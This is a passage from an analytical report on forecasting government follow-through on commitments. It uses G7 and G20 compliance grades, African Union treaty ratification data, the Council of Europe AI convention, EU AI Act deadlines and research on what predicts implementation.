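The Open Government Partnership grades promises in a way that avoids some of these problems. Eight governments founded it in 2011 to make public administration more transparent. Each member works with civil society groups to write national action plans, which usually cover two years. Reviewers independent of the governments have since graded thousands of the resulting commitments.

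Reviewers of open-government commitments judge completion as not started, limited, substantial or complete, and separately judge whether the commitment made government more open. If a government promises a public register of the algorithms its ministries use, and publishes one on time that lists three minor systems, the commitment is complete but has changed very little. On the Toronto scale, the same government could get +1, with no second grade to show how little had changed.

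Grading every commitment in a plan also prevents analysts from choosing which ones to assess, but governments still decide what to promise and can fill a plan with projects that are already under way. Under a multilateral AI strategy, every member is expected to do the same thing, including those that had no intention of doing it. Completion rates from the partnership therefore probably overstate how much of such a strategy will be completed, especially if a summary counts substantial progress as completion.

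### Which forecasts the scores can inform

Past compliance scores are a good base rate for forecasting future ones. All seven AI commitments with a G7 score reached at least 75%, so the next one has perhaps a 90% chance of doing the same if the marking rules stay the same. The estimate should be lower for an interim report, or if the commitment requires a specific product from each government.

The scores can also help forecast whether a government will take some visible action within a year. Across the four G7 AI commitments from 2019, 2024 and 2025 with published grades for each member, 27 of the 32 grades (84%) were full compliance, five were partial, and none was a failure. Only one of the four commitments had full compliance from all eight members.

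That last figure matters most for plans that require something of every member. If each government has an 84% chance of complying and they act independently, the chance that all eight comply is about 26%. For the 55 members of the African Union, it is less than one in 10,000. Governments do influence each other, so the true chance is higher, but no realistic amount of influence would make compliance by every member likely.

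G7 governments are also much richer than most African ones and have far more officials working on AI. The African Union's own first year of grades as a G20 member, which covers commitments made in 2024, is a closer guide. The African Union fully complied with three of the 12 commitments on which it was graded, partially complied with eight and failed to comply with one, for a score of 58%. One of the three it fully complied with was a promise to support its own economic integration under Agenda 2063.

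## Ratification records and legal deadlines

Tracking a treaty takes much less judgment than scoring compliance, which depends on how graders weigh seminars, grants and speeches. Each step has a date in a public register, so two people who look up the same treaty should get the same answer. By contrast, officials and auditors disagreed about how much the European Union had spent on AI. Governments adopt a treaty's text, sign it, ratify it (often after a vote in parliament) and then deposit proof of ratification with the body that keeps the register. A signature usually shows only that a government intends to join. The treaty normally enters into force after a fixed number of ratifications.

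### Three African treaties

The Malabo Convention, which covers cyber security and data protection, is the African Union treaty closest in subject to AI. The other two treaties in the table cover trade and the right to move between African countries.

| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Ratifications deposited | Entry into force | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malabo Convention | 27 June 2014 | 15 | 16 by July 2024 | 8 June 2023 | 8 years 11 months |
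| Continental free trade agreement | 21 March 2018 | 22 | 49 by January 2026 | 30 May 2019 | 1 year 2 months |
| Free movement protocol | 29 January 2018 | 15 | 4 by May 2026 | Not yet | Over 8 years |

Most of these dates come from the African Union's status lists, which have a line for every member state. The required numbers of ratifications come from Digital Watch's *Zambia ratifies AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* and Namibia Economist's *49 AU members ink free trade pact*.

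The number of ratifications required doesn't explain why some treaties took longer than others, since the trade agreement needed the most and got them fastest. According to the African Union's *List of countries which have signed, ratified/acceded to the Agreement* (2023), it had its fifteenth ratification within 11 months. The Malabo Convention took almost nine years to get that many.

The free movement protocol is an even closer comparison. The African Union's *List of countries which have signed, ratified/acceded to the Protocol* (2019) shows that 30 states signed it on 21 March 2018, the day governments adopted the trade agreement. Four had ratified it by July 2019, and no others had done so by May 2026. *Africa on the move* (2026) attributes the delay to worries about security, public opinion and whether other countries would open their borders in return. *AU renews push for Free Movement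 Protocol amid ratification delays* (Amoh Junior, 2025) reports that the African Union Commission tried to speed up ratification by holding a four-day meeting in Accra in July 2025 with officials from 13 member states.

The same union, with mostly the same governments, therefore produced one of its quickest treaties and one of its most persistent failures within two months of each other. A forecaster needs to know much more than which body adopted a promise.

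### Checking claims against the register

The African Union's *Second Ten-Year Implementation Plan* incorrectly reports that 54 states ratified the trade agreement in "one year, one month, one week and one day". Counted from 21 March 2018, that period ends on 29 April 2019, one day before the twenty-second ratification in the register. The plan seems to have combined the number of signatures with the time it took to get 22 ratifications.

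News reports contain similar mistakes. DW's *Why Don't All Africans Have Free Movement Within Africa?* counts 32 signatories of the free movement protocol in addition to the four states that ratified it, but the status list shows 32 signatories including those four.

The Union's online overview of its treaties has columns for adoption, entry into force and last update, but when a treaty has no date of entry into force, the date of the last update can appear in its place. A quick reader could wrongly conclude that the free movement protocol took effect on 1 July 2018. The overview also dates the trade agreement's entry into force to 22 May 2019, eight days earlier than the status list does. The status lists are the better source for resolving a forecast.

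A forecasting question has to specify which step of ratification counts. Cape Verde ratified the Malabo Convention on 13 November 2020 but deposited its instrument of ratification nearly 15 months later, on 5 February 2022, and only deposits count towards the threshold for entry into force. Signatures are a poor guide to ratification. Of the 16 states that the African Union (2024) lists as having ratified the convention, eight had never signed it, and 13 of the 21 signatories had not ratified it.

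### How to count treaties that are still waiting

The two African Union treaties in the table that have entered into force took about five years on average. That average underestimates the usual wait, because it leaves out the protocol that has been pending for more than eight years. Counting the protocol as a failure would also be wrong, since it could still enter into force. Statisticians call such a case censored, because only the minimum length of its wait is known so far.

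The simplest way to use censored cases is to estimate a yearly rate. Divide the number of treaties that entered into force by the total number of years that all the treaties spent waiting, including those still waiting. Here two treaties entered into force in 8.9 + 1.2 + 8.3 = 18.4 years of waiting, so the rate r is about 0.11 a year. If the rate stays constant, the probability that a new treaty is in force within T years is

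P = 1 − exp(−rT)

At a rate of 0.11 a year, the probability over five years is 1 − exp(−0.11 × 5), or 42%. Leaving out just one treaty, the free movement protocol, would raise the rate to 0.20 and the probability to 63%.

Three treaties are too few to rely on, but the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, the overview described above, allows a larger sample. It lists 19 treaties adopted from 2000 to 2009, not counting a statute that took effect on the day it was adopted. Fourteen have a date of entry into force. The calculation below assumes that the other five had not entered into force when the Union last updated their entries, between 2016 and 2020. It also treats the 2013 adoption date printed for a revised conservation treaty as a misprint for 2003.

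Fourteen of those 19 treaties entered into force over a combined wait of about 118 years, a rate of 0.12 per treaty per year. The next table compares the formula with what happened.

| Years since adoption | Formula, at 0.12 a year | Share of the 19 in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

The method is crude but fits surprisingly well. It suggests that a new African Union treaty has roughly an even chance of being in force after five or six years, and perhaps a one-in-five chance after two. The true figures may be a little higher because some of the Union's old entries are incomplete.

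### When a constant rate misleads

The formula works much less well for a treaty that has already waited a long time. In the first six years after adoption, the 19 treaties entered into force at a rate of 0.16 per treaty per year. After that, only one more did so in about 37 combined years of waiting, a rate of about 0.03. The rate probably falls because popular treaties enter into force early, so those still waiting are increasingly ones that governments dislike or have forgotten, rather than because age itself makes a treaty harder to ratify.

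The free movement protocol would have a 39% chance of entering into force by the end of 2030 at the overall rate of 0.12, and an 11% chance at the later rate of 0.03. Even 11% is probably too high, because the protocol needs 11 more ratifications and has had none for seven years.

Age alone would have been a misleading guide to the Malabo Convention's prospects. In June 2020, six years after its adoption, it had not entered into force and had eight of the 15 ratifications it needed. Seven of those eight had arrived since the start of 2018, a rate of 2.8 a year. At that rate, the remaining seven would have arrived by the end of 2022. The fifteenth came in May 2023, about four months later than projected.

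The time since a treaty's adoption is most useful for forecasting when the treaty is new. Once countries start to ratify it, the pace of ratification is usually better evidence, provided there are enough ratifications to measure it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In October 2026, the Council of Europe's convention still had only one of its five required ratifications, at least three of which must come from the Council's member states.

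A lack of signatures has not held up the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. There were 18 signatories by the end of 2025 and 21 by June 2026, of which 15 are member states of the Council of Europe. None of the European Union's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three required ratifications from member states will probably have to come from those 15, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and several very small states.

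Reports of ratification are also worth checking against the register. An update dated August 2025 to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. More than a year later, none of the three had ratified it, and France is not a signatory.

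The convention can be in force by the end of 2029 only if the fifth ratification arrives by 31 August that year, because of the three-month waiting period. That leaves a little under three years for four more ratifications. If ratifications arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of getting at least four in that time depends heavily on the rate.

| Average pace | Chance of four more in time |
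| --- | --- |
| One every two years, as so far | 5% |
| One a year | 29% |
| Two a year | 80% |

One ratification is too few to estimate the pace reliably, and the pace could easily pick up, since many governments take two or three years to get a treaty through parliament. The African Union's rate of 0.16 a year for treaties in their first six years gives a second estimate, a 39% chance of entry into force by the end of 2029. Earlier Council of Europe conventions would be a better reference class, because they involve the same governments and similar thresholds. Until someone calculates the rate for those conventions, about one in three is a reasonable estimate for 2029. Entry into force by the end of 2027 is unlikely, with only about a 6% chance even at two ratifications a year.

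### The EU AI Act's deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to how risky its use is, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds all 27 member states without needing their ratification. It sets many deadlines for governments, companies and the European Commission, so it is a good test of whether deadlines hold when they are legally binding.

| Duty | Original date | What happened | Delay |
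| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 states had finished by 17 June 2026 | Over 10 months for the other 18 |
| Issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still in draft in late July 2026 | Over 5 months |
| Start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Started that day | None |
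| Watermark the output of systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Apply the rules to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Apply the rules to high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The start of the Commission's enforcement powers was the only date in the table that held, because those powers began automatically. Duties that required someone to write a document or pass a law ran late, which then affected companies' deadlines. Makers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and border control, were supposed to follow technical standards and official guidance. Many of these were still unfinished in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop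 on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on transparency were both still drafts at that point.

The Union responded by changing the law. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025. Under the first version, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have applied six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates for certainty and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The final law set December 2027 and August 2028 as the fixed dates.

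The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied, so companies did not legally miss that deadline. A question such as "Will the high-risk rules apply by 2 August 2026?" should resolve as no, but "Will companies meet their obligations on time?" has no good answer unless its author planned for a postponement.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, shows that the amendments also added bans. From 2 December 2026, they prohibited systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. But lawmakers weakened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures that support this.

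### National authorities and late directives

The duty to name national authorities is the most useful of these for forecasting, because all 27 governments had the same task and deadline. Each had to choose at least one body to supervise AI products on the market and one to oversee the organisations that test them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most governments behind schedule a week before the deadline.

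The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law, and six had named no authority. Of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland had laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six of the 27 states (22%) were on time. The late states include Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have large and capable administrations, and Estonia, which is well known for its digital government.

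The same share of European governments, 22%, met the non-binding 2019 deadline for AI strategies, counting only those that still had one to write. Naming an authority differs from writing a strategy because it often requires an act of parliament, but there is no sign here that making the deadline binding led more governments to meet it.

Governments did better on a related duty, naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. All 27 have done so, although the Institute doesn't record how many met the deadline of 2 November 2024. Most only had to list organisations that already existed. Austria and Germany each listed about 20.

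Counting the governments with a bill in parliament is more informative than assuming a constant rate, which would probably underestimate how many of the remaining states will finish by the end of 2027. Nine of the 27 states finished in the first 22 months. That is a rate of about 0.22 a year for each unfinished state, which implies a total of only 14 by the end of 2027. But several others were already close in June 2026. Poland's lower house had just passed its bill, and the German cabinet had approved one in February.

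Directives provide a longer record of the same kind of delay. Each government has to write a directive's objective into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition, whereas the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly. For example, governments had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, a directive on cyber security. The following month, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states because they had not reported full transposition, and in May 2025 it moved to the next stage against 19 of them. About 15% were therefore on time and 30% had finished within seven months, close to the figures for AI authorities.

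The Commission's single market scoreboard shows fewer delays than these results suggest because most of the directives it covers are years or decades old. It reports each country's transposition deficit, which is the share of all single market directives that are past their deadline and that the country has not fully transposed. The average deficit has usually been around 1%. If 1,000 directives are in force and a country is late with ten, its deficit is 1%, but if only 20 of the 1,000 fell due in the past year and all ten late ones are among them, the country missed half of its recent deadlines. The scoreboard shows that European governments nearly always transpose directives eventually. For a forecast about a particular deadline, the relevant number is the share of governments that finished on time, which can be very low for new digital laws.

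The EU can take governments to court and ask for fines, which probably explains why they eventually transpose nearly all directives into national law. The African Union cannot do this over its AI strategy, so a forecaster should be wary of assuming that African governments will catch up as quickly as European ones after missing a deadline.

### In force but not in use

A treaty's entry into force is a legal fact, but it is weak evidence of what happens in the countries that joined. The Malabo Convention took effect with 15 members, so it did not bind the other 40 states of the African Union. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) argues that this limits the convention's credibility as a continental agreement. A forecaster who counts treaties in force would still record it as a success for Africa.

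States may also ratify an agreement but do little to implement it. Zhuwakinyu (2026), in *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions*, reports that 49 states had deposited their ratification of the free trade agreement by January 2026. But only 24 had officially published the lower tariffs they offer other members, seven years after the agreement entered into force, according to The Habari Network. Publishing them is one of the first practical steps towards using the agreement, because customs officers otherwise have no new rate to apply. Some trade was moving under the agreement, as members had issued 8,561 certificates of origin, the documents that let goods qualify for the lower tariffs, by mid-2025.

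The gap between ratification and implementation is harder to measure for treaties about how governments behave. The African Union's charter on democracy and elections has been in force since 2012, and 39 states have ratified it, but Zawya reports a weak score of 42% for progress on governance under Agenda 2063. Agenda 2063's second ten-year plan cites ratification of the charter as a sign of improvement, then warns in the next paragraph about the return of coups. The low score and the coups don't prove that the charter failed, because there might have been more coups without it. Testing that requires a comparison with countries that did not ratify.

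Trackers of the authorities designated under the AI Act don't show whether those authorities can inspect AI systems. Governments had to name their authorities by August 2025 and also report those authorities' funding and staff to the Commission (DLA Piper, 2025). A government can meet the first requirement with a law that names an existing telecoms regulator, but that regulator's ability to inspect AI systems depends on whom it has hired.

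The African Union has set a target for all 55 member states to incorporate every treaty needed for a united Africa into national law and put it into operation by 2033. These treaties include the free movement protocol, which 51 of the states would first have to ratify.

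## Statistical studies of what predicts follow-through

Official reviewers blamed the African Union's slow progress on a lack of money, weak support below the political level and, for its science strategy, a top-down design. These explanations are plausible, but a review of one disappointing plan can't test them, because successful plans may have had the same problems. Testing them requires comparing the outcomes of many commitments, some with the suspected cause and some without. Researchers have done this for summit promises, treaties, European directives and regional organisations.

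### Deadlines, ministers and strong wording

The studies of commitments closest in form to AI strategies use the Toronto compliance grades described earlier. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analyses 5,407 grades for 277 commitments that G20 leaders made from 2008 to 2018. It uses regression to estimate how the score varies with one feature while holding others constant, including the size of each member's economy and the year. The average score was 71%.

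| Feature | Difference in compliance score |
| --- | --- |
| The commitment contains a specific date | 15 points lower |
| It mentions developing countries | 10 points lower |
| It uses strongly binding words, such as "pledge" instead of "support" | 12 points higher |
| G20 ministers met on the same subject | 4 points higher |
| The summit made ten more commitments on the same subject | 3 points higher |

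Kirton and Rapson explain the first row by arguing that a date makes a commitment harder to comply with. Opening one course would fulfil a government's promise to expand AI training, but not a promise to train 10,000 officials by December. The first row therefore does not mean that a secretariat would get more done by deleting the dates from its plan. For a forecaster, the average compliance score is probably too high a starting point for a milestone, even before allowing for partial credit, because milestones have dates by definition and many of the promises in the average do not.

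The estimates are also less certain than they would be if the 5,407 grades were independent. Each commitment has about 20 grades, one per member, and they all share the same date and wording, so the effective sample for testing those features is closer to 277, the number of commitments. All the features together explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. Kirton and Rapson acknowledge that this may mean governments act largely independently of what their leaders promise at summits.

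In *AI for Global Governance*, the same two researchers (Rapson and Kirton 2024) later used more data and a simpler outcome, whether or not a member complied. They had 5,994 grades for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20, covering summits up to 2021. They describe their results as changes in the probability of compliance, but these are almost certainly changes in the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). One result is a 110% increase for commitments on macroeconomic policy, which as a change in probability would raise the G20's average full-compliance rate from 54% to more than 100%.

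Read as odds, the G20 results imply the following for a promise that would otherwise have a 54% chance.

| Feature of the G20 promise | Change in odds | Chance of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministers met on the subject before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers met on it after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| More binding language | +37% | 62% |
| A timeframe of several years | −37% | 43% |
| A specific date | −40% | 41% |
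| A sum of money to be mobilised | −55% | 35% |

Both studies therefore found effects in the same direction for dates, wording and ministerial meetings. They share most of their data, so the second is only a partial check on the first. The effects were smaller for the G7. A ministerial meeting before the summit raised the odds of follow-through by 30%, and having an official-level body on the subject raised them by 22%. For a promise with the G7's average chance of 62%, these would raise the chance to 68% and 67% respectively. The result for official-level bodies is the closest these studies come to testing whether it helps to name an institution to do the work. The estimated benefit is modest, and leaders may set up such bodies mainly for subjects they already care about.

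The effect of a promise's subject was less consistent between the two groups. Promises on digital technology had 130% higher odds of compliance in the G7 but only 19% higher odds in the G20. Promises on international cooperation had 138% higher odds in the G7 but 40% lower odds in the G20. Strong compliance with digital promises in one group is therefore not enough reason to raise a forecast for an AI strategy.

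### How good is 88% accuracy?

Rapson and Kirton also trained a machine-learning model to predict which members would comply with which promises. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. It correctly predicted 88% of the G7 grades and 86% of the G20 grades that they had kept out of the training data. Kirton has since recommended that the G7 use AI to improve compliance.

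An accuracy figure should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome. G7 members fully complied in 62% of cases and G20 members in 54%, so someone who always predicted full compliance would be right that often.

| Method | G7 | G20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess full compliance | 62% | 54% |
| Random forest | 88% | 86% |

The model made less than a third as many errors as guessing. A standard regression model reached only 67% accuracy. That is five points better than guessing if the figure is for the G7, or 13 points better if it is for the G20.

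This comparison assumes that the model treats partial compliance as failure. If partial compliance counted as success, always predicting success would be right about 94% of the time and much harder to beat, because 62% full compliance and an average score of 78% imply that about 32% of G7 grades were partial. The stricter definition is more likely, because Rapson and Kirton give chances as low as 30% to 40% for some promises.

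A bigger doubt is how the holdout set was chosen, which Rapson and Kirton do not describe. If they drew it at random from all the grades, most of the grades for any one promise would have been in the training data. The model could then have learned that 14 of 15 members complied with a particular promise on tax, identified that promise by its subject, date and summit, and correctly predicted the grades of the other five members. That would not help with a new summit, whose promises have no grades yet. The large jump from 67% to 88%, using features that explain 7% to 8% of the variation in a regression, is consistent with this problem, but also with a model that found combinations of features that do predict compliance.

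A fairer test would train the model on summits up to a given year and predict results for the next. Rapson and Kirton's article lists 20 promises that could be used for such a test, the ones from the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit that the model rated least likely to succeed. They include halving the digital gender gap by 2030, with a predicted chance of 40% to 50%. But the G20 analysts graded only nine promises from that summit, so most of the list has no official result. Until someone runs the test on later summits, forecasters should treat 88% as an upper limit.

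### Treaties that changed something

A 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined whether treaties achieved their intended results, whereas compliance grades record what governments did. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project that reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

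*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not linked to better results. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, perhaps because a larger group has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it.

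The enforcement result is more credible because the researchers planned the comparison before seeing the data. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons of treaties by enforcement and by the number of countries involved. However, it counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, so the result does not show that public criticism works as well as a fine.

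The researchers put results as different as child labour and trade on one scale by converting them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a huge dataset can therefore look as strong as a large effect in a small one. The synthesis is good evidence about whether a type of treaty works, but it can't provide a number to add to a forecast. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that some of the treaties may lack rigorous studies rather than having failed.

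African regional agreements seldom include enforcement, the one feature that helped with follow-through. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements* graded ten agreements on cross-border conservation areas in southern Africa, and all ten got the lowest mark for regional enforcement. A government that neglected its duties faced no clear consequence. The African Union's AI strategy also lacks enforcement, because it is a recommendation and the Union's sanctions do not cover recommendations.

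The Sustainable Development Goals resemble an AI strategy more closely than treaties do, because they are non-binding and have target dates. In 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects and found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organisations talk about development, and had rarely changed laws or budgets. The review covers only the first years of a 15-year programme, and many of the underlying studies are of single countries or cities. But its finding fits the stages of implementation used here, in which adopting a plan's language is much easier for a government than funding it.

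### Can the government do the work?

In *Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements*, the political scientist Julia Gray tested whether regional agreements fail because their members are unable to carry them out. She used a survey of experts to compare what trade agreements promised with what members implemented. Countries with weak rule of law or poor infrastructure implemented less of what they had promised, especially if they had both problems. The measure is weak because experts who know that a country has poor roads and weak courts may assume that it also neglects its trade agreements.

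In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used records of meetings and trade, rather than expert opinion, to assess 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and shared languages would predict. About 52% were alive, 38% were "zombies" that kept meeting although their members traded less than predicted, and 10% were dead.

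Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real power to act and were in cities where skilled people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship supplement the US State Department pays its staff there. In southern Africa, for example, two trade organisations with overlapping members recruit from much the same pool. The State Department paid no supplement in Gaborone, where one is based, but its supplement in Lusaka, where the other is based, rose from 10% to 20% between 1997 and 2007. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM, based in Georgetown, Guyana, had trouble filling senior posts as conditions in the city got worse.

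Hardship pay is an indirect measure of staff quality, and it may also reflect crime or instability that harms trade directly. Gray controlled for members' wealth and conflicts, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. She also measured success by trade, which undervalues organisations that moved into other work. For example, the West African bloc ECOWAS achieved little on trade in its first 15 years but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

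Capacity also mattered for a human rights treaty. Cole (2015) found that countries with more effective bureaucracies complied better with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A government that breaks a promise may therefore have meant to keep it but lacked the capacity.

Experts on climate policy seem to share this view. David Victor and colleagues surveyed more than 800 of them in 2022 about countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. The experts tended to rate the most ambitious pledges as the most credible too, and the quality of a country's political institutions was an important factor in their ratings. These ratings are forecasts, so they show what experts believe predicts follow-through but can't confirm that the experts are right.

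In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) distinguishes a lack of capacity from a lack of political demand because they need different remedies. A ministry with nobody to write a policy needs trained officials rather than another summit, but training will not help if ministers don't want the policy. She adds that a stagnant organisation may recover, since continuing to meet can preserve its legal authority and expertise until politics change.

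### Why European directives are late

European directives are the best-studied case of domestication, and governments were missing their deadlines long before the cyber security directive NIS2. Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite earlier research which found that the Netherlands was late with 58% of directives adopted between 1995 and 1998, and that more than 75% of Italian measures were delayed, by two years on average. According to Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026), only four of the 27 governments had transposed a renewable energy directive by March 2026, although the deadline was 21 May 2025.

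Researchers have disagreed for decades about what explains follow-through. In *How Robust Are Compliance Findings?*, Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012) collected 37 studies containing 209 tests of 12 explanations. For each explanation, they counted how often the results went in the expected direction and checked whether this was more often than chance would produce.

The studies generally found that governments complied better when a directive was close to their existing law and when fewer parties, regions or chambers of parliament could block a decision. Results for administrative efficiency and governments' own policy preferences were inconsistent. The counting method gives tiny and large effects equal weight. The studies also concentrated on environmental and social policy, and often left out Scandinavian countries, which comply well, and southern ones, which comply poorly. Without these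 extremes, an effect of administrative quality is harder to detect.

Steunenberg and Toshkov included all 27 EU member states at the time and still found that more effective governments complied less well. They examined only four directives, chosen because they were likely to cause difficulty, so this result may not apply more widely. Legal fit mattered in their study too, as did the amount of discretion a directive left to governments.

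*Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union* (Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner, 2024) covers a much larger sample of 998 directives and up to 20,509 cases from 1994 to 2022. Governments implemented more complex directives later, and the European Commission opened more legal proceedings over them. Governments with greater administrative capacity coped somewhat better. Yet governments were more likely to report at least some national measures for complex directives, so a tracker that counted any reported measure as progress would make complexity appear to help implementation.

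Earlier findings on complexity conflicted, partly because most studies measured it by counting a directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose and have no legal force. Haag and colleagues analysed the binding text instead, including its length, readability and links to other laws. One of their measures still depends on which governments the Commission chooses to pursue.

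Administrative capacity probably has clearer effects in worldwide studies than in European ones because it varies more across the world. Even the weakest administration in the EU can usually draft a law, while some African governments may have only a few officials working on AI. The worldwide evidence is therefore the better guide for a plan with 55 African member states.

### Seven candidate predictors

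The table sorts the usual explanations by how well these studies support them. "Only asserted" means reviewers often name the factor but none of these studies tests it properly.

| Predictor | Main evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated money | Reviews of African plans blame its absence. G20 promises that mention money do worse, but those are promises to raise money, not budgets already set aside | Only asserted |
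| Administrative capacity | Positive in Gray and Cole; inconsistent in European studies | Supported worldwide, mixed within the EU |
| Precise wording | Binding words go with higher compliance, dates with lower | Mixed |
| Monitoring | No link to treaty results in Poirier and Hoffman; ministerial meetings go with higher G7 and G20 compliance | Mixed |
| Enforcement | The only treaty design choice linked to better results outside trade and finance | Supported |
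| Few actors | Smaller negotiating groups and fewer domestic bodies able to block a decision both go with better results | Supported |
| Domestic interest | A close fit with existing law helps; results for governments' stated preferences are inconsistent | Mixed |

The finding on funding is the most surprising, since almost every review recommends more of it. Funding presumably affects whether a government can open a research centre, but none of these studies compared similar commitments with and without their own budgets, so the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence weighs against assuming that a new index or reporting system will improve results, though such monitoring can make failure easier to see, which helps forecasters.

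### When states promise what they already intended to do

Even a well-supported predictor of follow-through may not cause it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known version of this argument in 1996. They observed that states mostly comply with treaties, and argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with one that required a real change. They expected enforcement to matter much more for treaties of that kind.

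An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose 50 governments can sign a pledge to open an AI office within two years, and signing has no effect on what they do.

| Group | Governments | Open an office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already planned an office, and sign | 20 | 18 |
| Had no plans, but sign | 10 | 2 |
| Had no plans, and don't sign | 20 | 4 |

Of the 30 signatories, 20 (67%) open an office, compared with four (20%) of the 20 non-signatories. Among governments without plans, however, the rate is 20% whether or not they signed. A researcher who compared only the overall rates might credit the pledge with the 47-point gap.

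The same problem affects the predictors in the table. States may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Ministers may hold meetings on subjects where progress is already likely. Selection can also make deadlines look harmful even when they help, if leaders attach them mainly to difficult promises.

Some researchers have tried to correct for this. Ptashkina (2025), in *Overstated Gains?*, used trade data for nearly all pairs of countries from 1960 to 2019. She first estimated how likely each pair was to sign a trade agreement from features such as distance, cultural ties and past trade. She then compared pairs that signed with pairs that did not but had been about equally likely to, and discarded pairs with no good match.

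After the correction, country pairs with an agreement still traded 48% more in the long run than comparable pairs without one, whereas earlier studies typically put the increase at about 60%. In her model of a large Asia-Pacific agreement, the estimated gains nearly doubled when she used a standard method instead. About a third of the long-run increase came in the five years before an agreement entered into force, so a study that began on the official start date would miss part of the effect.

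Ptashkina reports that a simple model is nearly 90% accurate at predicting which country pairs have an agreement, which she takes as a sign of severe selection. But only 16% of pairs had an agreement in 2021, so if the 90% covers all pairs, always guessing "no" would have been right 84% of the time that year. Her correction works only for differences she could measure. If two governments sign because both have just elected leaders who favour trade, some of the 48% may still be due to those leaders' support for trade.

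Cole used a two-stage model, a common way to account for differences between countries that join a treaty and those that don't, and still found that bureaucratic quality improved compliance. Studying EU directives also partly avoids this selection problem, because governments can't choose which ones to transpose. Haag and colleagues point out that the EU makes the decision and member states carry it out separately, which leaves less room to pick only convenient policies. Their finding that complexity causes delay is therefore less open to the selection argument than findings about voluntary treaties.

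A forecaster can use a predictor without knowing whether it causes success. In the invented example, a signature is useful because it helps identify the governments that already had plans. It would stop being informative if a donor made signing a condition of aid, since governments without plans would then sign as well. Similarly, the African Union's Executive Council adopted the union's AI strategy for all 55 members, so adoption doesn't distinguish keen governments from reluctant ones. Steps that each government takes separately, such as ratifying the Malabo Convention or paying for an AI office from its own budget, are better evidence of its intentions.

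## How AI strategies have fared so far

The African Union's AI strategy is the main one outside Europe to have reached a deadline, since the first of its two phases ends on 31 December 2026. Most other multilateral strategies have no deadlines, or have deadlines some years away. For now, outsiders can mostly check early steps, such as whether governments have set up the bodies, written the documents and raised the money they announced.

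### What the African Union scheduled for 2025 and 2026

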